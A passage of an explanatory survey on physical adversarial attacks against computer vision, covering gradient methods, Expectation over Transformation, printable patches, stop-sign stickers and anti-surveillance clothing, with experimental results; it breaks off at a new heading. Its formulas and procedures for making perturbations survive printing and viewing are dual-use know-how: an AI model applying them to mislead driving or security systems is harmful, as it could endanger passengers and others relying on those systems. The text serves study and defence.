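# Physical adversarial attacks on computer vision, and their double use as threat and as protection from surveillance

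## What adversarial examples are and who uses them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The alteration is called a perturbation, and it can range from noise too faint to see to a conspicuous printed pattern. In computer vision the input is an image, and researchers at first studied perturbations made only to image files. A physical adversarial attack puts the perturbation in front of the camera instead, often as a patch, which is a visible pattern confined to one area, such as a sticker on a road sign or a print on a shirt. The sticker could endanger a car's passengers, while the shirt may let its wearer pass an automated camera unrecorded. Whether the shirt does harm depends a good deal on who runs the camera and who wears the shirt.

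Both uses account for a large share of the research. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) sorts physical attacks by task. In its 2026 revision, 37 of 68 papers concerned self-driving, 16 security surveillance and 11 face recognition.

### From pixels to an output

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers giving the strength of red, green and blue. The models discussed here are neural networks, which process these numbers through long chains of multiplication and addition with simple non-linear steps in between. Engineers set the multipliers, or weights, by training the network on many example images. Different kinds of model produce different outputs and fail in different ways.

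A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, and its typical failure is to assign the wrong one. Its last layer produces a score for each possible label, a standard function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability. A road-sign classifier will therefore label even a photograph of a tree as some road sign, unless its designers add a rule that rejects low probabilities.

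A detector has to find objects as well as name them. *You Only Look Once* (2015) introduced YOLO, a widely used design that does both in one pass. The network divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell. Each box has five numbers: two for position, two for width and height, and one for confidence. Confidence combines the probability that the box contains an object with how closely the box is expected to fit it. Each cell also has a set of class probabilities, which estimate how likely an object there, if one is present, is to be a person, a dog or a bus, for example. The software multiplies each box's confidence by its cell's class probabilities to get a score for each class, then discards boxes whose scores fall below a threshold.

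If a box round a pedestrian has a confidence of 0.8 and a "person" probability of 0.9, its score is their product, 0.72, which is above a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the confidence to 0.5, the score drops to 0.45 and the box disappears, leaving no pedestrian in the output. A classifier cannot fail in this way. But several boxes of different sizes usually cover the same object, and an attacker who wants to hide it has to suppress all of them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives this as the reason detectors are harder to attack than classifiers.

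Face recognition works by comparison. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a system in which a detector finds the face and crops the image tightly around it. A network then turns the crop into a list of 128 numbers, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere. The squared distance between two points ranges from 0, for identical faces, to 4. If it is below a threshold, the system reports that the two images show the same person. In the paper's illustration, a threshold of 1.1 classified every pair correctly despite differences in lighting and pose. Training used groups of three photographs, two of one person and one of someone else, and adjusted the network until the matching pair was closer together than the mismatched pair by a set margin. The network does not learn names, so an operator can add a new person to the database by storing one more list of numbers.

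Such a system can fail in three ways. The face detector may find no face, leaving nothing to compare. The system may place two pictures of the same person too far apart, or pictures of two different people too close together. The last error is known as a false accept. Some systems classify faces among a fixed list of people instead of comparing distances. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) attacked one such network, which gave a probability for each of 2,622 celebrities.

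Real surveillance installations chain several of these parts together. They commonly add tracking, which links detections from frame to frame, and sometimes thermal cameras for use at night (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*). A pattern that hides someone in a single frame may achieve little if the tracker picks the person up again in the next.

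### How small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network assign that label. The search nearly always succeeded, and the changes were so slight that people could hardly tell the altered image from the original. In one display, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich, whatever it showed.

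Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. When the same researchers added so much random noise to a set of handwritten digits that they were barely legible, the model still classified 51% of them correctly. With adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong, it classified none correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a cheap way to compute a good direction, the fast gradient sign method:

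x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x_adv is the adversarial example. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. It depends on the image, the label and the model's weights. The gradient ∇J has one entry for each pixel value, which gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, as +1, −1 or 0. The small positive number ε sets how far each pixel value may move.

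One way to make an adversarial example is to change every pixel value by the same tiny amount, each in whichever direction increases the model's error. The attacker finds these directions by computing the gradient of the error with respect to the image, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the error on a fixed set of images.

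A worked case shows why tiny nudges suffice. Take the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 inputs. Let the weights have an average size of 0.001, ignoring sign, so that no single input counts for much. Now move each input by 8/255, which is about 3% of the range from black to full brightness and hard to notice. The attacker moves an input down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative, so that every one of the 150,528 changes lowers the score. The total is

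150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

(slightly less in practice, since a pixel that is already black cannot get darker). If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in the most common model of this type, a drop of 4.7 lowers the model's confidence in the right answer from 90% to about 7%.

If the attacker had chosen each direction at random, the pushes would mostly have cancelled out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller. In general, the shift from the attacker's chosen directions is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if no single pixel changes more than before.

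Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Their results were consistent with this. Against one network trained on small colour photographs, the method produced an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, a much larger classifier, changing pixel values by the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image was enough to alter the label.

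The linear explanation has not held up as well as the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test. A network of this type is made up of linear pieces, so if the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction did. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for a weighted sum but only a rough guide to a deep network. NIST mentions another possible cause, that models rely on features that do not match human perception. Theorists are still working on the question, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates, but an attacker does not need the answer because the gradient is available either way.

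### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong output, while an untargeted attack aims for any wrong output. For faces and people, the usual terms are impersonation and dodging. Impersonation means being recognised as a particular other person, such as the owner of a locked phone. Dodging means not being recognised as oneself, or not being detected at all. Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to need smaller changes because any mistake is enough.

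The deployer of a face recognition system (the body that runs it, such as a police force or a shop) sets a threshold for how close a match must be. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder, because the numbers computed from the attacker's face must be closer to the victim's. It also makes dodging easier, because a smaller change in those numbers now counts as a mismatch. A looser threshold has the opposite effects, so a phone maker and a police force might reasonably choose differently.

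The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. NIST notes that researchers study this case mainly to learn how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the results. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights.

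Black-box attackers can't see the model's gradient, but they can estimate it by submitting many slightly different images and measuring how the scores change. If the system returns only labels, they can search for the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Both methods require access to the system's output, which someone walking under a ceiling camera in a shop doesn't have.

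The other way is to make adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target. Their tendency to fool models other than the one they were made for is called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues measured it in their first experiments by training several small models on handwritten digits and testing each one on the examples made for the others. Examples made against a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a narrower network, with layers of 100, in 20.3% of cases, while stronger random noise never fooled it. Some examples even fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of images.

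Transfer between models was patchy, though. Examples made for the narrower network fooled the wider one only 6.6% of the time, and a third model of a different design made errors on under 3% of the examples from either. NIST cites research that attributes such differences to the target's inherent vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute model. For anyone who cannot test against the real system, a strong white-box result is weak evidence of what will happen in use.

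### What makes an attack physical

In a digital attack, the attacker supplies the image file, so every pixel reaches the model unchanged. A physical attacker instead controls an object, and a camera produces the file. Sharif and colleagues stress that this attacker can choose what to wear but cannot control the lighting or distance, and has little control over the angle of the shot.

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides the process into steps. The attacker designs the perturbation on a computer and manufactures it, then a sensor captures it and passes the image to the model. Printing shifts the colours, fabric creases, and fine detail blurs at a distance. An early experiment with printed and photographed images showed that faint noise can survive some of this, but physical perturbations generally have to be much stronger than digital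 ones for the camera to pick them up. They also have to stay on the object. The fast gradient method as written alters the whole image, including background such as the sky, which an attacker can't physically modify. Attackers therefore often use patches and clothing, though some manipulate the light falling on the object or on the camera lens.

People can usually see a perturbation that a camera can pick up. To avoid notice, it therefore has to look ordinary, which is why Sharif and colleagues chose glasses.

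### Two kinds of user

One kind of user of adversarial examples wants the model's error to hurt someone who relies on the model. The standard example is the passengers of a car that misreads a stop sign, and another is the owner of a phone that unlocks for a stranger. The other kind is a subject, a person the vision system observes, who wants only to avoid being watched.

People who want to cause harm and people who want to avoid surveillance can face exactly the same technical problem. A perturbation that lowers a detector's "person" score for a pedestrian may keep a car from braking or a surveillance system from logging a passer-by. The pixels don't reveal which result the designer intended or, as Albert, Penney and colleagues observe in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), whether the person behind a mask is a protester or a bank robber. Security papers tend to call all of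 these people attackers, though Sharif and colleagues allowed that some would be "benign", such as a shopper who objects to merchants' aggressive use of face recognition. For that shopper, inconspicuous glasses also offer deniability, because the failure to recognise her could pass for an ordinary error.

The second kind of user can now buy adversarial clothing. Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, from July 2026, lists T-shirts covered in false faces from €35, made by the label Urban Privacy, and knitted hoodies at €620 from the Italian brand Cap_able. Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, argues in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* that people can refuse cookies on a website but not a camera in the street. Not all customers want to go unnoticed by other people. Nicole Scheller, who co-founded Urban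 Privacy, sees the clothes' eye-catching look as an advantage because it draws attention to the surveillance they are supposed to defeat.

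## Making a perturbation survive printing, distance and angle

The attacker's pattern changes at every step between the image file and the model, from printing to the camera's processing. Much of the research on physical attacks concerns how to keep the pattern effective despite these changes.

### From the file to the model

Printing does some of the worst damage to a perturbation, because a printer can reproduce only a limited range of colours, its gamut, and replaces any colour outside that range with one inside it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the loss for one printer by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it, and comparing each printed colour with the one requested. The median difference was 14.4, on a scale where people can barely notice a difference of 1, and the printed colours were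 on average 46% less vivid.

Printing errors can overwhelm a faint perturbation. Sharif and colleagues found that printing and scanning changed pixel values by 22.9 on average, while the digital perturbations that had fooled their face recognition network changed them by only 1.7.

Paper and cloth add their own tint and gloss, and the light may be dim, yellow or uneven. Distance then removes detail. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, so an object fills fewer of them the further away it is. Shrestha and colleagues, who studied decals on vehicle roofs seen from the air, express the loss as

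ρ = R · g / s

Here R is the number of pixels along one side of the pattern in the file, s is the printed length of that side in metres, g is the width of the scene in metres that one camera pixel covers, and ρ is the number of pattern pixels that fall across one camera pixel. For a 2-metre decal with 256 pixels to a side and a camera that covers 5.6 cm with each pixel, ρ is about 7.2. The camera therefore averages each block of roughly seven by seven pattern pixels into one, and the whole decal fills a square only about 36 pixels wide. A fine mosaic of red and green dots would reach the model as a flat brown. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that colours mix in the same way again when software resizes the photograph to the model's input size.

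A flat sign also looks half as wide when it is turned 60° away from the camera. The camera then corrects colours and compresses the picture, and each make does this slightly differently. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites research in which differences between cameras strongly affected an attack's stability.

*TRAP* (2026), which describes patches against robot-control models, reports that a patch optimised only as a digital image generally loses its effect in print. The earliest experiment on whether perturbations survive printing had more mixed results.

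### The first photographs of adversarial examples

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Their software used square codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out the images. They worked in ordinary indoor light and held the camera roughly straight above the page, but did not otherwise control the conditions. They did not prepare the perturbations for printing.

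They compared three ways of making the images. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, measured on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. The basic iterative method takes many steps of size 1, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping every pixel value within ε of the original. The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps, but towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so the network might classify a dog as an aeroplane.

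To measure what the printing and photography undid, the researchers defined a destruction rate:

d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)] · C(T(X_adv)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)]

X is a clean image, X_adv is its adversarial version, and T is the process of printing, photographing and cropping. C is 1 if the network labels an image correctly and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all the images. The denominator counts the attacks that worked as digital files, and the numerator counts how many of those stopped working as photos. Suppose the network labels 80 clean images correctly and the perturbation fools it on 60 of them. If the network labels 15 of those 60 correctly once they are photographed, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%.

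The table gives the results for 102 randomly chosen images in each experiment. Accuracy is the share of images for which the network's top-ranked label was correct.

| Method and ε | Accuracy, adversarial files | Accuracy, adversarial photos | Accuracy, clean photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Fast, 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
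| Least-likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class, 8 | 0.0% | 69.6% | 76.5% | 86.3% |

Photography barely weakened the fast images at ε = 16. The network's accuracy on them stayed at about 36%, less than half its accuracy on clean photos. The destruction rate was still 12.5%, because photography corrected some of the network's errors while introducing others. The least-likely-class images lost most of their effect. At ε = 8 they fooled the network every time as files, but it labelled 69.6% of them correctly when they were photographed. Its accuracy on clean photos was 76.5%, so the perturbation lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

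The method that was most effective on a computer was thus the least effective on paper. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the iterative perturbations. The iterative method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so the change to one pixel comes to depend on the exact changes to its neighbours, and a little blur or colour error disrupts the combination. The fast method makes a cruder perturbation that changes every pixel by the full amount, and more of it survives being photographed.

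Two of their other results fit this explanation. One set of experiments used only images that the network misread with at least 80% confidence before printing, which should have helped the attacker. The destruction rate did fall to 5.1% for the fast method at ε = 16, but it rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method. This suggests that the extra confidence came from patterns too delicate to survive being photographed. The researchers also applied single distortions to 1,000 images by computer. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which damage fine detail, undid as many as 80–90% of the iterative attacks.

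An attacker who prepared a perturbation for the camera could presumably do better, so Kurakin and colleagues described their figures as a lower bound. But the test also made the attack easier in one respect, because the camera faced the page and software straightened the picture before the classifier received it, which nobody does for a roadside sign.

### The objection from the moving car

A car approaching a stop sign films it from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this removes most of the danger, because a perturbation that works from one distance will fail from others, and the car's detector will read the sign correctly in most frames. A majority vote over recent frames would then outweigh the few errors.

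They printed perturbed stop signs on A4 sheets and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres. For perturbations made with the iterative method against the YOLO detector, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m. They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera mounted on the car's windscreen. The detector rarely misidentified the perturbed signs. In one approach, it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest.

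The results are less decisive than the paper's title. At 1.5 m the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs, compared with 65% at 0.5 m, so the attack had few detections left to suppress. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack was also crude, because it targeted every output of the detector at once, including the positions of boxes, when only the stop-sign score mattered. For fast-method perturbations made against a traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back, so more of them survived at a distance. The researchers thought these coarser patterns showed up better from afar. The experiments support the view that an ordinary perturbation works best at a certain distance, and that moving farther away does not always protect the model.

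Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact". In October 2017 the same group repeated the objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, after finding that another team's stop-sign stickers, which had fooled a classifier, did not fool two standard detectors. They added that detectors place their boxes inexactly, so a pattern meant to fool a detector must also survive small shifts of the box.

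### Optimising for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered the question by building the changes of view into the search. Their method is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. An ordinary attack alters an image until the model mislabels that one image. EOT alters it until the model mislabels it on average over a large family of simulated views. In symbols, it looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

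E_t [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

Each t is one transformation, for example "rotate by 10°, enlarge by a fifth and darken slightly". E_t is the average over all the transformations the attacker allows, weighted by how likely each is. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong label y for the transformed image. The rest is a penalty for visible change. LAB is a way of coding colours so that numerical distance roughly matches the difference a person perceives. x is the original image, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

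A computer cannot average over every possible view, so the program estimates the average by sampling. It draws a batch of random transformations and applies each one to the current pattern. For each resulting image, it computes the gradient of the score and traces it back through the transformation to the pattern's pixels. It then averages the gradients, changes the pattern slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the process with new random transformations. Because the views keep changing, the program cannot fit the pattern to the details of any single view.

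The same loop works for solid objects. It optimises the texture, the colouring on the object's surface, and the transformation includes drawing the object in a random pose. Gradients can be traced back through the drawing because, for a fixed pose and fixed lighting, every pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole drawing is therefore Mx + b, where x is the texture, M holds the weights and b is the background. If a pixel in the picture takes 70% of its colour from one texture pixel and 30% from the next, its gradient passes back to those two in the same proportions. Recalculating M and b for every pose is slow, so Athalye and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 views and required only 8 of them to be new each time. For objects they meant to manufacture, they also randomly varied the lighting, the camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

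The logarithm in the objective penalises a weak view more heavily than a plain average of the probabilities would. Suppose one pattern gets the wrong label with probability 0.99 from the front and 0.62 from the side, and another gets it with probability 0.8 from both. A plain average puts the first pattern slightly ahead, at 0.805 against 0.8. The natural logarithms average about −0.24 for the first and −0.22 for the second. Higher is better, so the search moves towards the second pattern, which works tolerably from both views. If the first pattern's probability from the side were only 0.05, it would rank lower on either average, and its logarithms would average about −1.50.

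Athalye and colleagues tested the method in three stages, all using white-box attacks on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels. They began with 1,000 flat images, trying each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the network gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of these views and the correct label in 0.9%. They then simulated solid objects, using ten models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target labels each. Across these 200 objects, the network gave the attacker's label in 83.4% of views on average, though the rate was much lower for some objects.

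Finally, they had two objects commercially 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each while walking round it. The network labelled the turtle a rifle, the intended target, in 82% of the photographs, something else wrong in 16% and a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso, again the target, in 59%, something else wrong in 31% and a baseball in 10%. It had recognised ordinary prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, and the turtle's second most common label was "revolver". A majority vote over frames, which Lu's group had relied on, would not have corrected these errors, because the network was wrong in most of the frames.

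The turtle shows that patterns of the kind Lu's group asked about can exist, but it leaves the question open for cars. The model was a classifier, not a detector, and the researchers made and photographed only two objects. In the optimisation, the objects rotated freely in every direction, but the simulated camera's distance ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, so the result answers the objection about angle much better than the one about distance.

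Lu's own group soon supplied some evidence on distance in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They took frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs and searched for a single pattern that lowered the average stop-sign score across all of them. The pattern fooled Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, when inserted digitally into new videos. They then printed three such patterns at full size, stuck them to a real sign and drove past. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which altered the sign far more drastically, did better, though the researchers suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign had helped.

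### What a wider range of views costs

Lu and colleagues needed only a tiny change to attack a single picture of a stop sign successfully. A pattern that had to work throughout an approach to the sign altered it conspicuously, even when they added a penalty for visible change. Athalye and colleagues likewise report that resisting rotation of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and that solid objects generally need larger perturbations than flat images.

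A simplified calculation suggests why. Each view has one best direction in which to change the pattern, given by the gradient for that view. An attacker who cares about only one view can point the whole perturbation that way. If there are n views whose best directions are at right angles to one another, a perturbation of the same total strength, shared equally among them, pushes only 1/√n as hard in each. To push as hard as before in every view, the attacker must make it √n times stronger, which is twice as strong for four views and ten times for a hundred. Real views overlap a good deal, since a sign at 10° looks much like a sign at 12°, so the increase needed is smaller. It still grows as the attacker adds views unlike those already covered.

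Shrestha and colleagues measured how much an attack weakens when one pattern has to work across many vehicles and views. Their decals were meant to stop a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image, from marking a vehicle as a vehicle. When they optimised a separate decal for each of 24 aerial images, with no limits on colour, the attack succeeded on all 24, and the model stopped recognising 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single decal of the same size, optimised for many vehicles and views, succeeded on 58.3% of the images and removed only 6.5% of the pixels outside its own area. Adding realistic printing constraints reduced the success rate to 41.7%. The custom decals are not practical attacks, because each was optimised for the same image it was tested on.

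EOT also doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will work on views outside the range the attacker simulated, and a range can be too wide for any perturbation to cover. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no perturbation could survive.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Attackers commonly add two further penalties to the search, which Sharif and colleagues introduced for their printed glasses. The non-printability score deals with colour. Let P be a list of colours that the printer can reproduce, each written as three numbers. The score of a pixel with colour c is the product of its distances from all of them:

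NPS(c) = ∏ |c − p|, over every p in P

The product is zero if c matches any colour on the list, because one of the factors is then zero, and large if c is far from all of them. The sum of all the pixels' scores is a penalty that steers the pattern towards colours the printer can reproduce.

The smoothness penalty, or total variation, deals with fine detail. For each pixel r_{i,j}, in row i and column j, it measures the difference from the neighbour below and the neighbour to the right:

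TV = Σ √[ (r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})² ]

In a row of 100 pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1), each of the 99 steps adds 1, for a total of 99. A gradual fade from black to white totals only 1. A distant camera would blur the stripes into grey but still record the fade, so the penalty steers the search towards patterns that could reach the model. The attacker minimises the attack's own loss plus the two penalties, each multiplied by a chosen weight.

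There are other ways to deal with colour. Athalye and colleagues varied the simulated colours at random and looked for a pattern that still worked, which suited a 3D printer whose colours differed from one print to the next. *TRAP* describes printing a reference board of colours, photographing it, and training a small network to predict how any colour will look once printed and photographed.

The usual non-printability score relies on a generic list of colours, which Shrestha and colleagues argue may have little to do with the printer in use. When they restricted the search to colours measured on their own printer, the average success rate rose from 65.5% to 77.5% against one segmentation model but fell from 55.3% to 43.4% against another. They do not identify the cause, but the number and vividness of the colours did not explain the difference. Three palettes similar to the measured one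 in both respects, but with different hues, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against the only model used for this comparison.

The contribution of the two penalties is uncertain. Bagley and colleagues made patches against a person detector with and without the smoothness penalty and found a negligible difference in digital tests, perhaps because the penalty is meant to help with cameras. They instead grouped the pixels into flat-coloured regions during the search, so that the pattern had larger features from the start. In digital tests, their best patch cut the detector's average precision, a standard score out of 100%, to 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for an established patch and 92.2% for random noise.

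### One patch in a real scene

Bagley and colleagues also complain that papers on physical attacks tend to present isolated successes, so readers learn little about where a patch stops working. To compare patches more fairly, they stood life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory and showed each patch on a screen in front of them, at distances from 2 to 9 metres and at a range of angles. The patches generally weakened with distance, but erratically, with large, unexpected spikes. Because the patches were shown on a screen, these results do not include printing errors. The researchers also tested the patches on detectors they had not been made for, but judged the physical results too poor to report.

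In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) set out to map such variation systematically. They argue for measuring a patch's "operational envelope", the distances, angles and other conditions in which it works once it is in place. To find it, they photograph a real scene from many positions, reconstruct the scene in 3D, attach the patch to an object in the reconstruction, and generate images from any viewpoint without changing the patch.

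They checked the reconstructions against real photographs of seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. For each object, they printed the patch, stuck it on, and took pictures from many positions, averaging about 305 per scene. The patch was meant to make a classifier give a particular wrong label. They also tested a common shortcut, warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it onto the image. The results below are for objects less than a metre away and for all photographs together.

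| Viewing condition | Success in real photos | Predicted by pasting | Predicted by *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, angle below 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m, 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| All distances and angles | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

For close, steeply angled views, pasting predicted success in about 60% of cases, but the real patch almost never worked. The last row alone doesn't show this problem and makes pasting look like a reasonable shortcut. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch keeps too much of its frontal appearance, while a real one becomes foreshortened. An attack tested only by pasting could seem far more dangerous than it is, or far more protective to someone relying on it for privacy.

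The results from the real photographs also don't fit simple rules. At 1 to 3 metres, the same patches succeeded in 66.89% of views at 45° or more, a higher rate than from the front. The test used only seven objects, so one or two easy ones might account for this figure.

Yuan and Zhang then used only reconstructions, with 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes containing traffic signs, and produced 2,457 views of each. The patches usually worked best near the view they were made for and less well as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes the drop was lopsided, because a car passes a sign along one path and on one side. Two detectors tested on the same patches also failed under different conditions. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at awkward distances and angles.

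The same tests measured how much each of the attacker's techniques contributed. Without EOT, a patch had almost no effect outside its original view. Simulating geometric changes, such as rotation, scale and perspective, accounted for most of the improvement, while simulating only blur or camera noise achieved almost nothing. Widening the simulated range helped only up to a point. The smoothness penalty helped modestly and the non-printability score hardly at all. The result for the non-printability score is little evidence of how it affects printed patches, however, because the reconstructed scenes contained the digital patch rather than a print of it.

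Small physical tests leave a lot of room for error even when the result looks clear. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and recorded no successful attacks in 21 trials. If the trials were independent, this showed only that the true success rate was probably below 13.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result was consistent both with a decal that worked as predicted and with one that did not work.

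*AdvScene* leaves out conditions that a patch would meet outdoors: changing light, shadows, weather, motion blur, surface reflections and the processing of particular cameras. It covers only images from ordinary cameras, though some cars also carry radar or laser sensors. It was least reliable at long range. For frontal views from 3 metres or more, it predicted a success rate of 42.17%, but the real rate was 24.70%. Yuan and Zhang therefore rest their main conclusions on views from less than 3 metres, a distance that a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in about a fifth of a second.

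## Stickers and patches on road signs and other objects

Stop signs have become the standard test object for physical attacks. They are flat, so researchers can print full-size copies, and a car that misses one may drive into crossing traffic. Results range from complete success against small research models to almost complete failure against cars sold to the public. They depend heavily on which model the researchers attacked and how they prepared the pictures.

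### Altering one sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, described a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. They wanted stickers that would make a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from many distances and angles, while passing for graffiti. The method searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

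λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_i [ J( f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y* ) ]

M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros as large as the image. Multiplying the perturbation δ by M removes it wherever the mask is zero, so what remains lies on the sign in the shape of a few stickers. ‖M·δ‖ measures the strength of the remaining perturbation, λ sets the weight of that term, and NPS is the non-printability score. Each x_i is a picture of the sign, and T_i moves, rotates and scales the stickers to fit the sign in that picture. J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from the attacker's chosen label y*, so here a low loss means a successful attack. E_i is the average over all the pictures.

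The average serves the same purpose as in EOT, but Athalye and colleagues simulated all their views. Eykholt and colleagues photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added simulated changes such as random crops and shifts in brightness. They argued that simulation alone can miss subtle physical effects. They also found that the position of the stickers mattered. To choose it, they first allowed changes anywhere on the sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, and looked at where the changes were concentrated. They then repeated the search, using a mask to confine the changes to sticker shapes in those areas.

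They photographed each sign in the laboratory from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 1.5 to 12 metres away and up to 60° to the side. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier also read an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. For a drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car, began filming about 76 metres from the sign, approached at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave a stop sign the label the attacker had chosen.

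| Perturbation | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers imitating written graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The often-quoted figures of 100% and 84.8% come from LISA-CNN, a small network that the researchers trained to distinguish 17 common American signs. It correctly classified 91% of its ordinary test images. GTSRB-CNN, which they trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, reached 95.7%. Some of the laboratory attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 1.5 metres away and 45° to the side, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

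Before each classification, the researchers cropped the picture by hand to match the pictures used in the search. When they cropped more loosely and at random, LISA-CNN gave the chosen label only 70% of the time on average, though it gave any wrong label 90% of the time. The method also worked on a microwave oven. With a sticker on the oven, Inception v3, the classifier from the turtle experiment, labeled it a phone in nine of ten views.

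### A patch for any scene

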